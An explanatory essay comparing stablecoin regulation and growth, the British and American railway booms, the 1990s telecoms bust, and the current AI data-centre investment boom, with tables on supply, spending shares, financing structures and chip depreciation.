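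Most of this has not started yet. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, finished its main rules only in October 2026. They take effect on 18 January 2027, the same day as the Act, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), and separate rules on money laundering will follow. The effects so far come from companies preparing for the Act. Circle and several others won preliminary approval for national trust banks in December 2025, and Tether launched a separate token designed to comply with the Act.

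If the law had held stablecoins back, supply should have taken off around 2025. The table uses figures from CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026), with the totals for earlier years calculated from the changes it reports.

| Year | Stablecoin supply at end | Change | Bitcoin's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $137 billion | −15% | −64% |
| 2023 | $130 billion | −5% | +155% |
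| 2024 | $203 billion | +56% | +121% |
| 2025 | $303 billion | +49% | −6% |
| 2026, to 26 November | $282 billion | −7% | −31% |

Growth clearly began before the Act. Stablecoin supply was below $30 billion during 2020 and about $162 billion at the end of 2021, when the United States had no stablecoin law. It grew faster in 2024 than in the year of the Act. Supply was roughly $260 billion when the President signed the Act, and it had grown by only about $22 billion by late November 2026, 16 months later. It fell more that November than in any month since TerraUSD collapsed. Supply tends to follow the token markets, except in 2023, when high interest rates gave people a reason to hold something that paid interest instead.

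Supporters of the legal explanation can answer that investors expected the law. The number of active stablecoins almost quadrupled after the November 2024 election, although Aldasoro and colleagues note that their total value was already rising. Batra and colleagues partly attribute growth in 2025 to clearer regulation in several countries.

In *Stablecoins*, a speech he gave as head of the BIS, Hernández de Cos (2026) argued that good rules do not create demand by themselves. He said that Japan has had a careful law since 2022, yet yen stablecoins are worth less than 0.01% as much as dollar ones, and that the strongest growth has come from Tether, which does not comply with the stablecoin laws of the major economies. Japan is not an entirely fair comparison, because few foreigners want to save in yen and Japan's banks work well. Tether did grow more in dollars in 2025, adding about $50 billion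 against about $31 billion for the more closely regulated USDC, but USDC grew faster, by 72% against 36%.

The law may therefore be changing which stablecoins people choose, and perhaps making companies more willing to use them, without having caused the boom. A fairer test of its effect will come after January 2027. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has said stablecoin supply could reach $3 trillion by 2030, which would require growth of about 80% a year for four years from the current level.

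### The central bankers' objections

The BIS's *The next-generation monetary and financial system* (2025) judged stablecoins by three tests (singleness, elasticity and integrity) and found that they fell short as the basis of a monetary system.

Singleness means that a dollar is worth a dollar whoever issued it. A shop doesn't ask which bank a customer uses, because banks settle with each other through accounts at the central bank. Stablecoins have no such arrangement, so a token can trade at 99.8 cents, or 88 in a panic. Versions of the same token on different blockchains aren't interchangeable either, and moving between them can be expensive or risky. Defenders reply that the gaps are usually tiny, and that USDC's worst weekend began with the failure of an ordinary bank. That is a fair defence of the reserves, but the price recovered because the government rescued the bank's depositors,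 which lends some support to the BIS's view that private money depends on public backing.

Elasticity is the ability to create money when the economy suddenly needs more. A bank can lend a firm money for wages by adding to the firm's account, but a stablecoin issuer has to receive a dollar before it can create a token. Supporters see this as a safety feature because the issuer does not lend to risky borrowers, and Hernández de Cos accepts that such issuers are generally less prone to runs than banks. He worries that if stablecoins drew deposits away from banks on a large scale, banks would have less to lend. The BIS's own model suggests that even $3 trillion of stablecoins would have only a modest effect on output. A run could still force issuers to sell Treasury bills quickly and disrupt the markets where governments and banks borrow.

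Hernández de Cos's most serious objection concerns integrity, meaning the prevention of crime. Anyone can hold stablecoins in a private wallet without showing identification. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimates that criminals and sanctioned organisations received at least $154 billion in tokens in 2025, 84% of it in stablecoins. The industry replies that this is less than 1% of all transactions, that the ledger is public, and that issuers can and often do freeze stolen money. But the total used to calculate that share is mostly trading and bot activity. The illicit stablecoin transfers, about $129 billion, look very large next to the $390 billion that McKinsey counts as genuine payments, although the two figures measure different things.

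The BIS has a stake in this debate because it is owned by central banks, whose money competes with stablecoins. It concedes that smart contracts can release a payment and an asset at the same moment, so neither side has to go first and trust the other to follow, and that competition from stablecoins could push banks to pay savers more. The BIS would like to get these benefits from a shared ledger that holds central-bank money and ordinary bank deposits as tokens. Its main trial, Project Agorá, involves eight central banks and more than 40 financial companies and has produced a working prototype. To go further, the members would have to agree on who governs the ledger, the same issue that caused trouble for TradeLens. Tether and Circle could start without such an agreement because traders already wanted to use their tokens.

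## Railways and fibre-optic networks: booms that left infrastructure behind

Traders paid for the first stablecoins, and other people later found uses for them. Some economists and investors think speculators have financed much larger infrastructure in the same way. People who bought railway shares in the 1840s or telecoms shares in the 1990s lost fortunes, but the tracks and cables remained, and the public got cheap transport and fast internet connections. If this argument is right, blockchain's boom may also have been worth its losses, provided it left something comparable.

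### Britain's Railway Mania

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843, almost all of it paid for by private investors. Lines from the 1830s had begun to pay good dividends, interest rates were low, and towns without a railway wanted one. Each new line needed Parliament's approval because the company needed the power to force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846 (Odlyzko, 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*).

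Promoters could start so many companies at once because investors paid for their shares in instalments:

1. A new company offered shares with a face value of, say, £20, and asked for a deposit of £2.
2. The buyer could sell the share straight away. Whoever held it later had to find the other £18.
3. Once construction began, the directors made "calls", each demanding another few pounds per share.
4. If a shareholder was two months late, the company could sue for the money or start to confiscate the share.

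A partly paid share was therefore a bet with borrowed money. Campbell (2011), in *Bubbles and Leverage*, used the formula for a futures contract to value it:

*f* = *S* − *K* × e^(−(*r* − *q*)*t*)

Here *f* is the price of the partly paid share, *S* is its price when fully paid, *K* is the amount still owed, *t* is the time until that amount is due, *r* is the interest rate and *q* is the dividend rate. Ignoring interest and dividends, a £20 share with £18 still to pay is worth £2. If investors decide the fully paid share will be worth £22, the partly paid one rises to £4, so a 10% rise in the railway's value doubles the investor's money. If they decide it will be worth £18, the investor loses the £2 he put in and still owes £18.

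Campbell compared fully and partly paid shares in the same companies and found that their prices moved together much as the formula predicts. People who bought shares in new railways in 1845 and sold them on the first day of trading made 107% on average, after adjusting for market movements. If they had paid for the shares in full, they would have made about 7%. By the end of that year, investors in 186 newly listed railways had paid £15.6 million of the £158 million they had committed, enough to build fewer than 19 of the railways.

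The calls came mainly between 1846 and 1848. Spending on construction peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, or 6.7% of national income, when the government budget was about £50 million. Odlyzko notes in another account that the railways employed roughly twice as many construction labourers that year as the army had soldiers. Shareholders who could not meet a call had to sell assets. Campbell studied 971 calls and found that a share fell by an average of 9.7% relative to other railway shares in the week of the call. Over five weeks the average fall was 4.7%, so about half the initial fall was temporary.

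A share index of established railways fell 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York & North Midland that had cost £50 when new and once traded at £120. By the end of 1849 they were worth £20.

### What the railway investors got wrong

British railways took in £6 million in 1845. Odlyzko calculates that investors were implicitly counting on about £60 million a year by the early 1850s, more than a tenth of national income, but in 1852 the railways took in £15 million. Newspapers constantly warned about the boom, but nearly all the critics were concerned with where the money for construction would come from, and hardly any asked whether there would be enough passengers and freight afterwards.

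Promoters forecast revenue by hiring "traffic takers" to measure the existing traffic on roads and canals, a method that had worked very well in the 1830s. The official forecasts of the 1840s put profits at only about 7% of the cost of construction. They were too optimistic about almost everything, but investors thought them too cautious. The table applies Odlyzko's estimates of the average errors to an imaginary line with a budget of £100,000. For revenue, it uses a shortfall of 35%, the middle of his range.

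| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of construction | £100,000 | £150,000 |
| Revenue in a year | £11,670 | £7,580 |
| Running costs | £4,670 (40% of revenue) | £3,790 (50% of revenue) |
| Profit | £7,000 | £3,790 |
| Profit as a share of cost | 7% | 2.5% |

Government bonds paid about 3% with far less risk.

Campbell disagrees that the shares were overpriced. At the peak, the new railways needed to pay dividends of at least 5.3% on their capital to match the return on other companies' shares. Established railways were paying up to 7.2%, and the new ones promised an average of 7.9% in their prospectuses. But these figures justify the prices only if the forecasts were reasonable. Inexperience doesn't explain the mistake well either, since *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) found very few naive investors in the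 shareholder records.

The investors also had a recent success to learn from, a smaller British boom in the 1830s. Share prices collapsed at first, but people who kept their shares did well, and anyone who listened to the sceptics in 1837 missed a good investment. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) calls the boom a counterexample to the usual warning about manias.

By 1852 companies had completed about 60% of the roughly 12,000 miles of railway that were open or approved, and traffic kept growing. Railway revenue reached £109 million in 1905, and the network peaked at about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s. Investors in 1845 had imagined 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, so their estimate of the size was right but some seventy years early. In October 1845 the writer William Aytoun published a satire about a railway through an empty Scottish glen. By 1894 two railways ran through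 the valley that readers took to be the setting.

### Jay Cooke and the crash of 1873

American companies expanded the country's railway network from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872. Spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of national income. The companies raised more than three-quarters of the money by selling bonds, according to the financial historian Liaquat Ahamed (*I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, 2026). A railway with disappointing traffic can stop paying dividends, but it defaults if it stops paying interest on its bonds.

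The most ambitious project was the Northern Pacific, which was to run from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast through sparsely populated country. Its banker, Jay Cooke, had sold $2 billion of government bonds to the public during the Civil War, and he promised to raise $100 million for the railway. The bonds paid 7.3%, so interest on the full amount would have been $7.3 million a year, starting long before the line could earn that much.

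By the beginning of 1873 Cooke had raised $14 million. War between France and Prussia had disrupted the European markets that usually bought American bonds, and the Rothschilds, who ran the world's largest bank, would buy railway bonds only with a guarantee from the US government. American investors also had reason to hesitate, because companies had built competing lines along the same routes, and in late 1872 barely 100 of the 350 railway companies were paying dividends.

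Cooke kept construction going by lending the railway money from his own bank. The bank's depositors could withdraw their money at any time, but the railway could not repay its loans for years. On 18 September 1873 the big New York banks refused to lend Cooke more, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years a third of American railway bonds had stopped paying interest, and hardly anyone was building new lines.

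Creditors lost their money, but the track stayed in place. Bankrupt railways generally kept running trains while the courts reorganised their debts, and new owners completed the Northern Pacific in 1883. Two more building booms ended in busts. In *Boom*, a defence of bubbles, Hobart and Huber (2024) point out that a quarter of the American network was in bankruptcy by 1894, yet cheap freight helped companies create the first national brands.

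The Northern Pacific is evidence against the idea that customers must come before investment, because most of its future customers had not yet moved to the land along the route. The government had given the company tens of millions of acres, which it sold to settlers, who then needed a railway to ship their wheat. Building ahead of demand eventually worked, but too late for most of the people who had lent the company money.

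### Fibre, Global Crossing and WorldCom

In 1996 Congress opened the American telephone business to more competition. New companies sold shares and bonds to pay for fibre-optic cables, glass strands that carry data as pulses of light. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) argues that the new rules and new technology together made forecasting unusually difficult.

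The most important forecast was false. People in the industry repeated that internet traffic was doubling every three months or every 100 days, when it was actually doubling about once a year. Over four years, doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic by about 25,000, compared with 16 for annual doubling. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* reports that a trade association later traced the false claim to a February 1997 press release from WorldCom, a large telephone and internet company, and to a US government report based partly on WorldCom's data.

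Investors' second mistake was to apply the internet's growth rate to all traffic, when telephone calls and companies' private data lines still filled most of the network. Odlyzko's slide deck *What caused the telecom crash* gives the shares and growth rates for American long-distance networks at the end of 1997. The last column projects them forward four years.

| Type of traffic | Share in 1997 | Growth per year | Size in 2001, if all traffic in 1997 = 100 |
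|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Telephone calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Demand therefore grew about fourfold, which matches Odlyzko's estimate of the actual growth. Over the same four years, companies increased the length of fibre in the ground fivefold. Engineers meanwhile learned to send many colours of light through one strand at once, each carrying its own stream of data. If a strand carries 25 colours instead of one, and each colour carries four times as much data as before, the strand's capacity rises a hundredfold. A company could get this increase by replacing the equipment at each end of a cable, without digging up the cable. With five times as much fibre and a hundred times the capacity per strand, total capacity grew 500-fold while demand grew fourfold.

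According to a widely repeated estimate, only 2.7% of installed American fibre was in use by 2002. Carriers with unused cables cut prices to compete for the limited business available, and the price of capacity fell by about 65% a year for two years. A carrier that had borrowed on the assumption of steady prices could be unable to pay its lenders even if it filled its cables.

Global Crossing planned for demand to double each year, rather than accepting the mistaken claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days. It built a cable across the Atlantic to sell capacity to newcomers, whom the established telephone companies would have overcharged. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, says that the company's error was expecting competitors to have trouble getting undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. They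 got all of these, because investors who believed the 100-day figure were willing to fund them. Global Crossing also expanded into networks on land, and later used misleading accounting. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt.

WorldCom followed in July with what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. It had hidden its falling profits by treating everyday costs, mostly fees to other carriers for using their lines, as capital expenditure. A company that pays $1 billion in fees has to subtract all of it from that year's profit. If it pretends it bought equipment with a ten-year life, it subtracts only $100 million. Investigators eventually found about $11 billion of false accounting, and Bernard Ebbers, the former chief executive, went to prison.

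Shares in internet companies had already crashed. An index of 400 of them rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then lost 80% in nine months, according to *Bubbles and Crashes*, a history by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch. The combined revenue of telephone and internet companies still grew each year, but Odlyzko found that business collapsed for the manufacturers that had supplied them.

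The research firm Caslon cites an OECD estimate that American companies sold more than $30 billion of international telecoms infrastructure to foreign buyers for $4 billion between 2000 and 2004. At about 13 cents on the dollar, buyers could profit while charging prices too low to keep the original owners in business.

Odlyzko's impression, from talking to people in the industry, is that carriers never used much of this surplus fibre because better fibre soon came on the market. If so, the surplus fibre did less to make online video and cloud computing possible than people often say. Carriers reused the empty pipes instead. A carrier digging a trench would often lay four pipes and pull fibre through only one, and years later it could push the new fibre through the others. This is only a plausible account, and Odlyzko was asking engineers for solid data on it. But because digging is a large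 part of the cost of a network on land, the pipes may have been worth more than the fibre.

### Carlota Perez's theory

In 2002, after the telecoms industry had crashed, the economist Carlota Perez published *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, which argues that such crashes come in the middle of a technological revolution, not at the end. Perez identifies five revolutions and dates each from a symbolic event: a mechanised cotton mill in 1771, the Rocket locomotive in 1829, Andrew Carnegie's steelworks in 1875, the Ford Model T in 1908, and Intel's microprocessor in 1971.

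A technological revolution has two halves of about thirty years each. The first is the installation period, when financiers lead. New technology appears while older industries are running out of profitable projects, and investors looking for better returns start to fund it. Their early profits attract more investors, share prices rise far above what earnings justify, and companies build far more than they can sell. The frenzy also spreads the new infrastructure and overcomes resistance from established businesses.

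Then the market crashes. During the recession that follows, the public demands reform and governments write new rules. If the rules are well designed, the deployment period begins. Established companies lead, investing to serve customers rather than to please stock market investors, and the technology spreads through the whole economy until its markets are saturated and investors start looking for the next technology.

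The 1840s fit this account well, but the crash of 1873 does not, because Perez's dates place it at the end of the railway revolution, when the industry should have been mature. One could respond that the theory describes the leading country and that the United States was still catching up, but adjustments like this make a theory easier to defend after the event.

Bertrand Roehner, a physicist who studies financial markets, enjoyed the book but saw a basic problem. There are only five revolutions, so a theory with more than five adjustable features can fit all five without explaining anything (Roehner (2003), in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*). Most of the evidence is also descriptive. Roehner suggested collecting better numbers and adding smaller revolutions within single industries, such as nylon or jet airliners.

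The theory's dates are also flexible. In 2002 Perez treated the dot-com crash as the turning point, which implied that a golden age should follow. In 2019 she wrote that the turning point was still under way, with two frenzies so far and no golden age. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, thought in 2021 that the deployment period had already happened and was nearly over. Because Perez and Thompson put the same twenty years in different halves of the cycle, the theory is of little use for predicting when a golden age will follow a boom. It is more useful as a reminder that a crash does not settle whether a technology is any good.

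### Was the bubble necessary?

The best argument for bubbles is that they fund inventions that are worth more to the public than they cost but would lose money for their owners. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American companies captured 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. At that rate, an invention worth $1 billion to society would earn its owner $37 million. No sensible investor would spend $100 million on it, even though the public would gain far more than that.

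William Quinn and John Turner, who have written a history of bubbles, accept in *The Bubble Triangle* (2020) that some have been useful. A bubble can leave behind technology that others build on, fund projects that a more rational market would reject, and encourage people to start companies. Hobart and Huber go further, arguing that shared excitement lets many groups work on different parts of a new system at the same time, each confident that the others will finish theirs.

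However, Nordhaus's figure supports a government subsidy just as well as a bubble. In much of Europe, governments planned the main railway lines, and those countries got railways too. Quinn told Harford that building through a bubble left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems. Odlyzko (2016) thinks planners in the 1840s would probably have built an even less efficient system, because almost everybody then had the wrong idea of where demand would come from. Both may be right, since a planner who waited ten years would have known much more.

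People who admire the infrastructure that survived a boom tend to forget the value of waiting to build it. Suppose a company spent £1 million in 1848 on a line that few people needed until 1880. At 3% interest, that money would have grown to about £2.6 million by then, so building too early more than doubled the real cost. Fibre is a worse case, because it became outdated while it lay unused. Sometimes a whole technology becomes outdated. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) gives the example of American canals from the early nineteenth century, which the railways made redundant.

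The damage can also spread well beyond shareholders. After Northern Ireland's housing bubble, Quinn and Turner saw friends and students who had trained as architects and builders emigrate or start again. The worst losses come when banks fail, as Cooke's did. Quinn finds the 1840s somewhat reassuring because British banks mostly stayed out of railway shares. But Britain still had a severe financial panic in 1847, which many people at the time blamed partly on the railways' demand for money.

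Odlyzko thinks the 1830s railway boom succeeded, and that it is easy to argue the 1840s boom helped the British economy as a whole. The 1860s boom was a disaster for investors, and he told Harford that its benefits to the public may not have outweighed their losses. All three booms left railways behind, so surviving track does not by itself show that a bubble was worthwhile.

### What blockchain's boom left behind

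Railway companies collected money from shareholders in instalments and paid it to labourers and ironworks, but buying a bitcoin on an exchange funds no construction, because the money goes to the previous owner. The market value of all tokens therefore does not measure spending on blockchains. Much less money reached builders, through token sales, venture capital and payments to miners.

Some of the money paid for software. Anyone can copy Ethereum and the programs that run on it for free, and stablecoins are the clearest example of their wider use. Code doesn't wear out, but programmers have to repair it and keep it secure, and many of the projects from 2017 have no programmers left.

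The boom also paid for research in cryptography, especially on zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything more, for instance that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, but for decades the proofs were too slow for most uses. Blockchain developers wanted them for hiding payments and for compressing thousands of transactions into one short proof, and from about 2016 they paid mathematicians and engineers to make them faster. In 2025 Google added a zero-knowledge age check, unrelated to tokens, to its Wallet app. Google's own researchers designed it and might have done so without the boom, but money from tokens had made their field much larger.

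Mining sites are blockchain's closest equivalent to railway track. The chips in a modern bitcoin mine can do only one calculation, so they are nearly worthless for anything else. The land, substation and grid connection are much more useful, because a new data centre can wait years for power. Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, went bankrupt in December 2022. In 2024 it began signing twelve-year contracts to convert its sites for CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI and had itself started in 2017 by mining ether on graphics processors. Like the spare pipes in the telecoms trenches, the sites were valuable because their owners could refill them with newer equipment.

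It was lucky that cryptocurrency mining left behind grid connections that AI data centres can use, but mining was an expensive way to get them. Miners chose sites for cheap electricity, often far from cities, and many of the buildings need new cooling and better data links before they can house AI chips.

Hobart and Huber count Bitcoin among the achievements that bubbles have produced, and Computer Weekly's *Bitcoin is a bubble, but manias can have economic benefits* compares it with the railways. Thompson suggested that crypto might be in an early installation period of its own, and that its lasting infrastructure would be the wallets people had installed. Perez, by contrast, listed blockchain in 2019 as one of several technologies within the present revolution. Wallets are a weak substitute for railway track, because anyone can install one in minutes and a country that had skipped the boom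 could catch up almost immediately.

The bigger difference is in the demand for the infrastructure. In early nineteenth-century Britain, coal could cost twice as much a dozen miles from the mine as at the pit, even where the roads were good. Odlyzko calls the lack of transport "a searing pain". Railways were already earning £6 million a year when the Mania began, and internet traffic was doubling every year before companies laid most of the new fibre. Blockchains also had customers, but most wanted to trade. Ethereum's games drew few players even when fees were low.

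The supposed benefit of overbuilding is cheap capacity after a crash. Carriers sold bandwidth for a fraction of its old price, and other companies found uses for it that the original investors had not planned. Blockchain capacity also became cheap after the fee cuts of 2024, but so far traders and bots have taken most of it. This may change, since the Northern Pacific's customers took a decade or more to arrive. But the settlers who came to farm needed a railway, while most of the new uses proposed for blockchains already have a working alternative.

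## AI spending measured against earlier investment booms

Most of the money invested in AI pays for building data centres and the electricity supply to run them. Railway investment also went mostly into construction, but most of the money spent on tokens did not.

Estimates of AI spending as a share of American output differ. The research group Epoch AI counted about 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026 (Juniewicz, 2026, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*). The research firm TS Lombard expected about 2% for the whole year (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*), and Fortune (2026) reported almost the same estimate from the investment firm Apollo. Liaquat Ahamed, the historian of the 1873 crash, put the share at 2% to 3% in Fortune.

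### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI uses national statistics and counts only investment in the United States. It adds up data-centre construction, networking equipment, and computer spending above the 2015–2022 trend. Subtracting the trend removes office laptops and servers that companies would have bought without an AI boom. With that equipment included, Juniewicz puts computing infrastructure at about 1.5% of output, up from an average of 0.7% before the boom.

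The higher estimates usually start from companies' accounts. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five spent $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 came to $755 billion, or 2.4% of American output. But that percentage divides worldwide spending by one country's output, and the spending total includes items such as Amazon's parcel warehouses. Company totals can also be too low. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, point out that cloud companies increasingly rent data centres that others paid to build.

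A rough calculation accounts for most of the gap. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, West (2026) put the first-quarter spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $130.65 billion. The table shows the 2.4% estimate adjusted towards Epoch AI's definition. The calculation uses 70% as the American share of the spending, which is Epoch AI's assumption for networking equipment.

| Measure | Annual rate | Share of US output |
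|---|---|---|
| Forecast for five companies in 2026, worldwide | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| Four companies' spending in the first quarter, times four | $523 billion | 1.7% |
| The American part of that | $366 billion | 1.2% |
| The same, minus the American part of their 2022 spending | $261 billion | 0.8% |

The exact match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out Oracle and the smaller companies that rent out AI computers. Still, it suggests that the estimates mostly describe the same boom. The 0.8% figure better measures what AI had added to American investment by early 2026, while the 2.4% figure better reflects how much the big companies are putting at risk.

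Neither figure shows how much AI adds to economic growth. The United States imports many of the computers, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate output. Soto and colleagues found that in some quarters imports offset much of the investment. Estimates of the remainder vary widely. In a March 2026 draft, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, attributed essentially all American growth in the last quarter of 2025 to AI investment. Pantheon Macroeconomics, which Wachter and Wachter cite, attributed to it about a fifth of the growth over the year ending in that quarter.

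### Is it bigger than the railways?

The most ambitious comparison is in *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), the later version of that draft, which the Brookings Institution published in September. It starts from the cost of one large site for training AI models. A site that draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 American homes use, costs roughly $8.2 billion. Computers account for $5.6 billion, the building for $2.2 billion and the power supply for $0.4 billion. A gigawatt of capacity therefore costs about $41 billion.

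Van Nieuwerburgh then estimates how much of the planned capacity companies will actually build. In the central case, they finish 183 gigawatts by 2032 and about 117 more later, and abandon 227. Investment from 2025 to 2032 totals $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year. By the same measure, railway investment averaged 2.24% from 1870 to 1890 and telecoms network investment 1.10% from 1996 to 2003, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

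Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledges that the historical figures were calculated in different ways, and that the railway figure is probably too low because it leaves out locomotives and wagons. The AI figure includes computers, which make up two-thirds of the cost of a site and play roughly the same role in a data centre as trains do on a track. A fair comparison would include both or leave both out. Without computers, AI investment would average about 1.2% of output, roughly half the railway figure.

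The comparison also uses averages over many years, but booms do their damage at the peak. American railway spending reached nearly 5% of national income in the early 1870s, and British railway spending reached 6.7% in 1847. AI spending in 2026 was well below both, even on the most generous measure, but clearly above the peak of the telecoms boom, which Wachter and Wachter put at about 1.5% of output.

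The claim that AI will outgrow the railways therefore depends on data centres that nobody has built yet. Forecasts of spending on them change quickly. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of average spending rose from 2.8% of output in the March draft to 3.63% six months later.

### Where the money comes from

For most of the boom, the big technology companies paid for their investment out of profits, which neither the railway promoters nor the new telephone companies of the 1990s could do. That is changing. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the capital expenditure of the same five companies at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. He expected it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to exceed the cash coming in from their businesses. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a January bulletin from the BIS, the bank that central banks own, already described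 a move from cash flows to debt.

The bank Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the companies would need about $2.9 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2028, and that more than half would come from outsiders. About $1.15 trillion would be debt:

| Type of debt | Amount | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Private credit | $800 billion | Investment funds lend directly, instead of banks |
| Corporate bonds | $200 billion | Companies borrow from investors in their own name |
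| Structured finance | $150 billion | Lenders bundle claims on rents or loans and sell shares of the bundle |

Meta's Hyperion data centre shows how a company can use borrowed money without reporting much new debt. Van Nieuwerburgh describes the deal in detail:

1. Meta owned the whole project, which will have about 2 gigawatts of capacity and cost around $30 billion. It sold 80% of it to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion.
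2. The joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 by selling bonds that run until 2049.
3. Meta will rent the site from 2029 on five successive four-year leases. It can give up all or part of the site each time a lease ends.
4. If Meta leaves, the owners sell what it gives up. Meta has guaranteed a minimum value and must pay the difference if the sale brings in less.

Meta did not have to report either the later rents or the guarantee as debt, although it is certain to owe one or the other. In exchange, it accepted a higher interest rate on the financing. Beignet pays 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds, which adds over $5 billion over the life of the loan. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that the largest cloud companies had about $970 billion in lease commitments, with $660 billion of that off their balance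 sheets.

Debt makes up about 90% of Hyperion's value, so a 10% fall in the site's value would wipe out the owners' stake, much as a small fall in a railway's value could wipe out the deposit on a partly paid share. Meta's guarantee protects the bondholders from this, but only if Meta can pay. The risk has therefore returned to Meta, and an investor would have trouble finding it in the company's accounts.

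Some suppliers also invest in their own customers. In September 2025 the chip maker Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill new data centres with Nvidia's chips. Its rival AMD offered OpenAI the right to acquire about 10% of AMD's shares as OpenAI bought AMD chips. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* quotes a hedge-fund manager, Doug Kass, complaining that the industry was "buying its own revenue in circular fashion".

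Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI company, which spends the $10 billion on chips. The chip maker gets its cash back and reports $10 billion of sales, but in effect it has swapped chips for shares. The swap can be a sensible bet if the AI company has paying customers, but the sales are poor evidence of demand because the seller provided the money. In the 1990s, telecoms equipment makers similarly lent money to the new telephone companies that bought from them, and lost heavily when those customers failed.

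### How a fall in AI shares could spread

In a passage quoted by New Left Review, the BIS warned that a fall in AI investment combined with a stock-market crash could do more damage than previous booms suggest. It pointed to the large number of investors who own American shares to profit from AI, and to hidden borrowing that could spread losses to credit markets. Van Nieuwerburgh makes a similar point about deals like Hyperion, which can make investors' risks more closely linked and harder to see.

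*Dead Load* (Rastogi, 2026) reports that the main American index of chip makers' shares fell 12.25% on 5 November 2026, its worst day since March 2020, leaving it more than a third below its June peak. Rastogi disagreed with investors who saw the fall as a chance to buy.

Investors who bought shares in data-centre landlords for safety, such as pension funds, may not get much protection in a crash. Van Nieuwerburgh found that these shares used to move about half as much as the stock market and now move about as much.

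The analyst Advait Arun had warned that many data-centre loans would come due at about the same time. By the summer of 2026, Arun thought bond sales had made this less dangerous, according to PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026). Arun was still concerned that the industry depended on a few customers and financed assets over periods that did not match their useful lives.

### How long the chips last

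Suppose a company spends $100 billion on AI chips. If the chips remain useful for five years, it must recover $20 billion a year, and if they last only three years, it must recover $33 billion a year. Investors also want a return, so the last column adds one of 10% a year, assuming equal payments at the end of each year.

| Useful life | Yearly income to recover $100 billion | With a 10% return |
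|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $50 billion | $58 billion |
| 3 years | $33 billion | $40 billion |
| 5 years | $20 billion | $26 billion |
| 30 years | $3.3 billion | $10.6 billion |

Electricity, staff and repairs are additional costs. The 30-year row is closer to the position of a railway or cable owner, who could survive several bad years and still recover the cost. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* notes that railways stayed useful for decades and the land under the track can keep its value even longer.

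Servaas Storm, an economist who argues that the AI boom must end in a bust, thinks specialised chips could become economically obsolete within two or three years. The companies' accountants assume longer lives but disagree on how long. In 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the speed of progress in AI, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half.

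A chip can usually run for more than three years, but it becomes obsolete once a newer one does so much more work with the same electricity that the owner would rather use the power and floor space for the new one. When computers are scarce, customers will rent old chips too, and in 2025 cloud companies were still renting out a model that Nvidia launched in 2020. If demand fell, old chips would be the first to stand idle. How long chips stay useful therefore depends partly on the boom, and a company that assumes they will stay useful for five years is assuming that demand will stay strong.

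Buildings and power lines last longer than the computers, but they account for little of the yearly cost. If the cost of the $8.2 billion site is spread over five years for the computers and 25 years for everything else, the computers cost $1.12 billion a year and the rest about $0.1 billion. The buildings may also become outdated before their loans are repaid. A rack of ordinary servers used 5 to 10 kilowatts, but a rack of AI chips can use well over 100, so older data centres often need expensive new wiring and cooling. Another jump of that size could mean that the sites companies are building now need similar upgrades.

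Lenders have some protection because the cloud companies mostly buy the chips with their own money and borrow against the buildings. But some lenders have begun to accept chips as security. Van Nieuwerburgh compares these loans to aircraft leasing, though aircraft keep their value much longer.

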